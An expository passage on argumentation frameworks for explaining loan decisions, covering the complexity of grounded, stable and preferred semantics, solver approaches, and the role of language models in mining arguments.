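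A bank can therefore run its graph under more than one semantics. If the verdict is the same, the bank has little need to justify its choice of semantics. If the verdict changes, the bank should tell the applicant. Otherwise, the woman with two conflicting witnesses would not know that she would have got her loan under another standard semantics.

### How hard is the computation?

The grounded extension is easy to compute. Each round of the procedure either accepts at least one new argument or stops, so a graph of 1,000 arguments needs at most about 1,000 rounds. The problem can be solved in *polynomial time*, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the graph gets bigger.

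Many questions about preferred and stable semantics are much harder in the worst case. A hundred arguments form about 10³⁰ possible sets, and nobody knows a method that always avoids an enormous search. The table gives the difficulty of three questions, using results that Cerutti, Thimm and Vallati and Ulbricht and Wallner report:

| Question | Grounded | Stable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in at least one extension? | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
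| Is it in every extension? | polynomial | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a strong explanation of it? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A "yes" answer to an *NP* question is easy to check given the right evidence, here an extension that contains the argument, while a "no" answer to a *coNP* question is easy to check given a counterexample. "Complete" means that the question is as hard as any in its class. Π₂ᵖ questions are harder still, because even a counterexample is hard to check. Showing that an argument isn't in every preferred extension requires finding a preferred extension without it and proving that this set can't be enlarged.

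The last row shows how much computation strong explanations require, since they have to work in every sub-graph that contains them. If 20 arguments lie outside the explanation, there are about a million such sub-graphs. Checking that a strong explanation is also minimal, meaning that nothing can be dropped from it, is even harder.

Ordinary explanations take less computation. Ulbricht and Wallner give a fast test of whether an admissible set contains anything unnecessary. The test deletes one argument, then keeps removing any argument that the rest no longer defend. If the topic remains, the set was too big. In the loan graph, deleting *d* from {*a*, *c*, *d*} leaves {*a*, *c*}, which still contains the loan argument *a*. Deleting *c* as well leaves *a* undefended, so {*a*, *c*} is minimal. Finding an admissible set that contains the topic is the hard part. When the grounded extension contains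 the topic, software can start from that extension and trim it with the same test, so the explanation is quick to compute.

For the hard questions, Vassiliades and colleagues describe two kinds of solver. One kind translates the graph into a standard problem, often a list of yes-or-no conditions, and passes it to general-purpose software, so it benefits whenever that software improves. For the loan, the conditions would include "not both *a* and *b*" and "if *a*, then *c*". The other kind runs algorithms written for argument graphs, which can use shortcuts that general software would not use.

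These worst cases don't rule out graphs of a useful size. For their comparison, Cerutti, Thimm and Vallati computed the accepted arguments under preferred, stable and two other semantics for random graphs of up to 200 arguments, and for graphs derived from assumption-based argumentation with up to 1,500. Their experiment measured agreement rather than speed. They also describe a neural network that predicts which arguments are credulously accepted, with an accuracy of 80% or more in certain cases. The network is fast, but its predictions come without a defence to show the user. They suggest the grounded extension as a simpler approximation, which also has the advantage that every argument in it has a finite dispute tree.

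Computing the strengths in a QBAF without cycles takes one pass through the graph, so even the graph of a large neural network is quick to evaluate.

### What do language models change?

Language models mostly help with the first problem. A bank no longer has to write every argument by hand, although somebody still has to check the arrows between arguments. Language models are less suited to the other two problems. Choosing a semantics is a policy decision, and Vasileiou and colleagues recommend leaving the calculation to a formal solver, with the language model only proposing arguments and relations. Graphs built from conversations are small enough for a solver to handle easily. For example, the Reddit threads in Bhargava and colleagues' data contain about eleven argument units each.

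Current mining software also avoids cycles, which can distort a dispute. Bhargava and colleagues allow a statement to support or attack only earlier statements, so their graphs can't contain cycles. The full version of the system by Pirozelli and colleagues rules them out too. On graphs without cycles, Dung's semantics all agree and the computation is fast. But the applicant's claim that the bank was at fault and the engineers' claim that it wasn't can no longer attack each other. Because the engineers spoke second, the graph records only their attack. Nothing attacks the engineers' claim, so it defeats the applicant's and the bank refuses the loan. With both attacks in the graph, grounded semantics would have left the question open.
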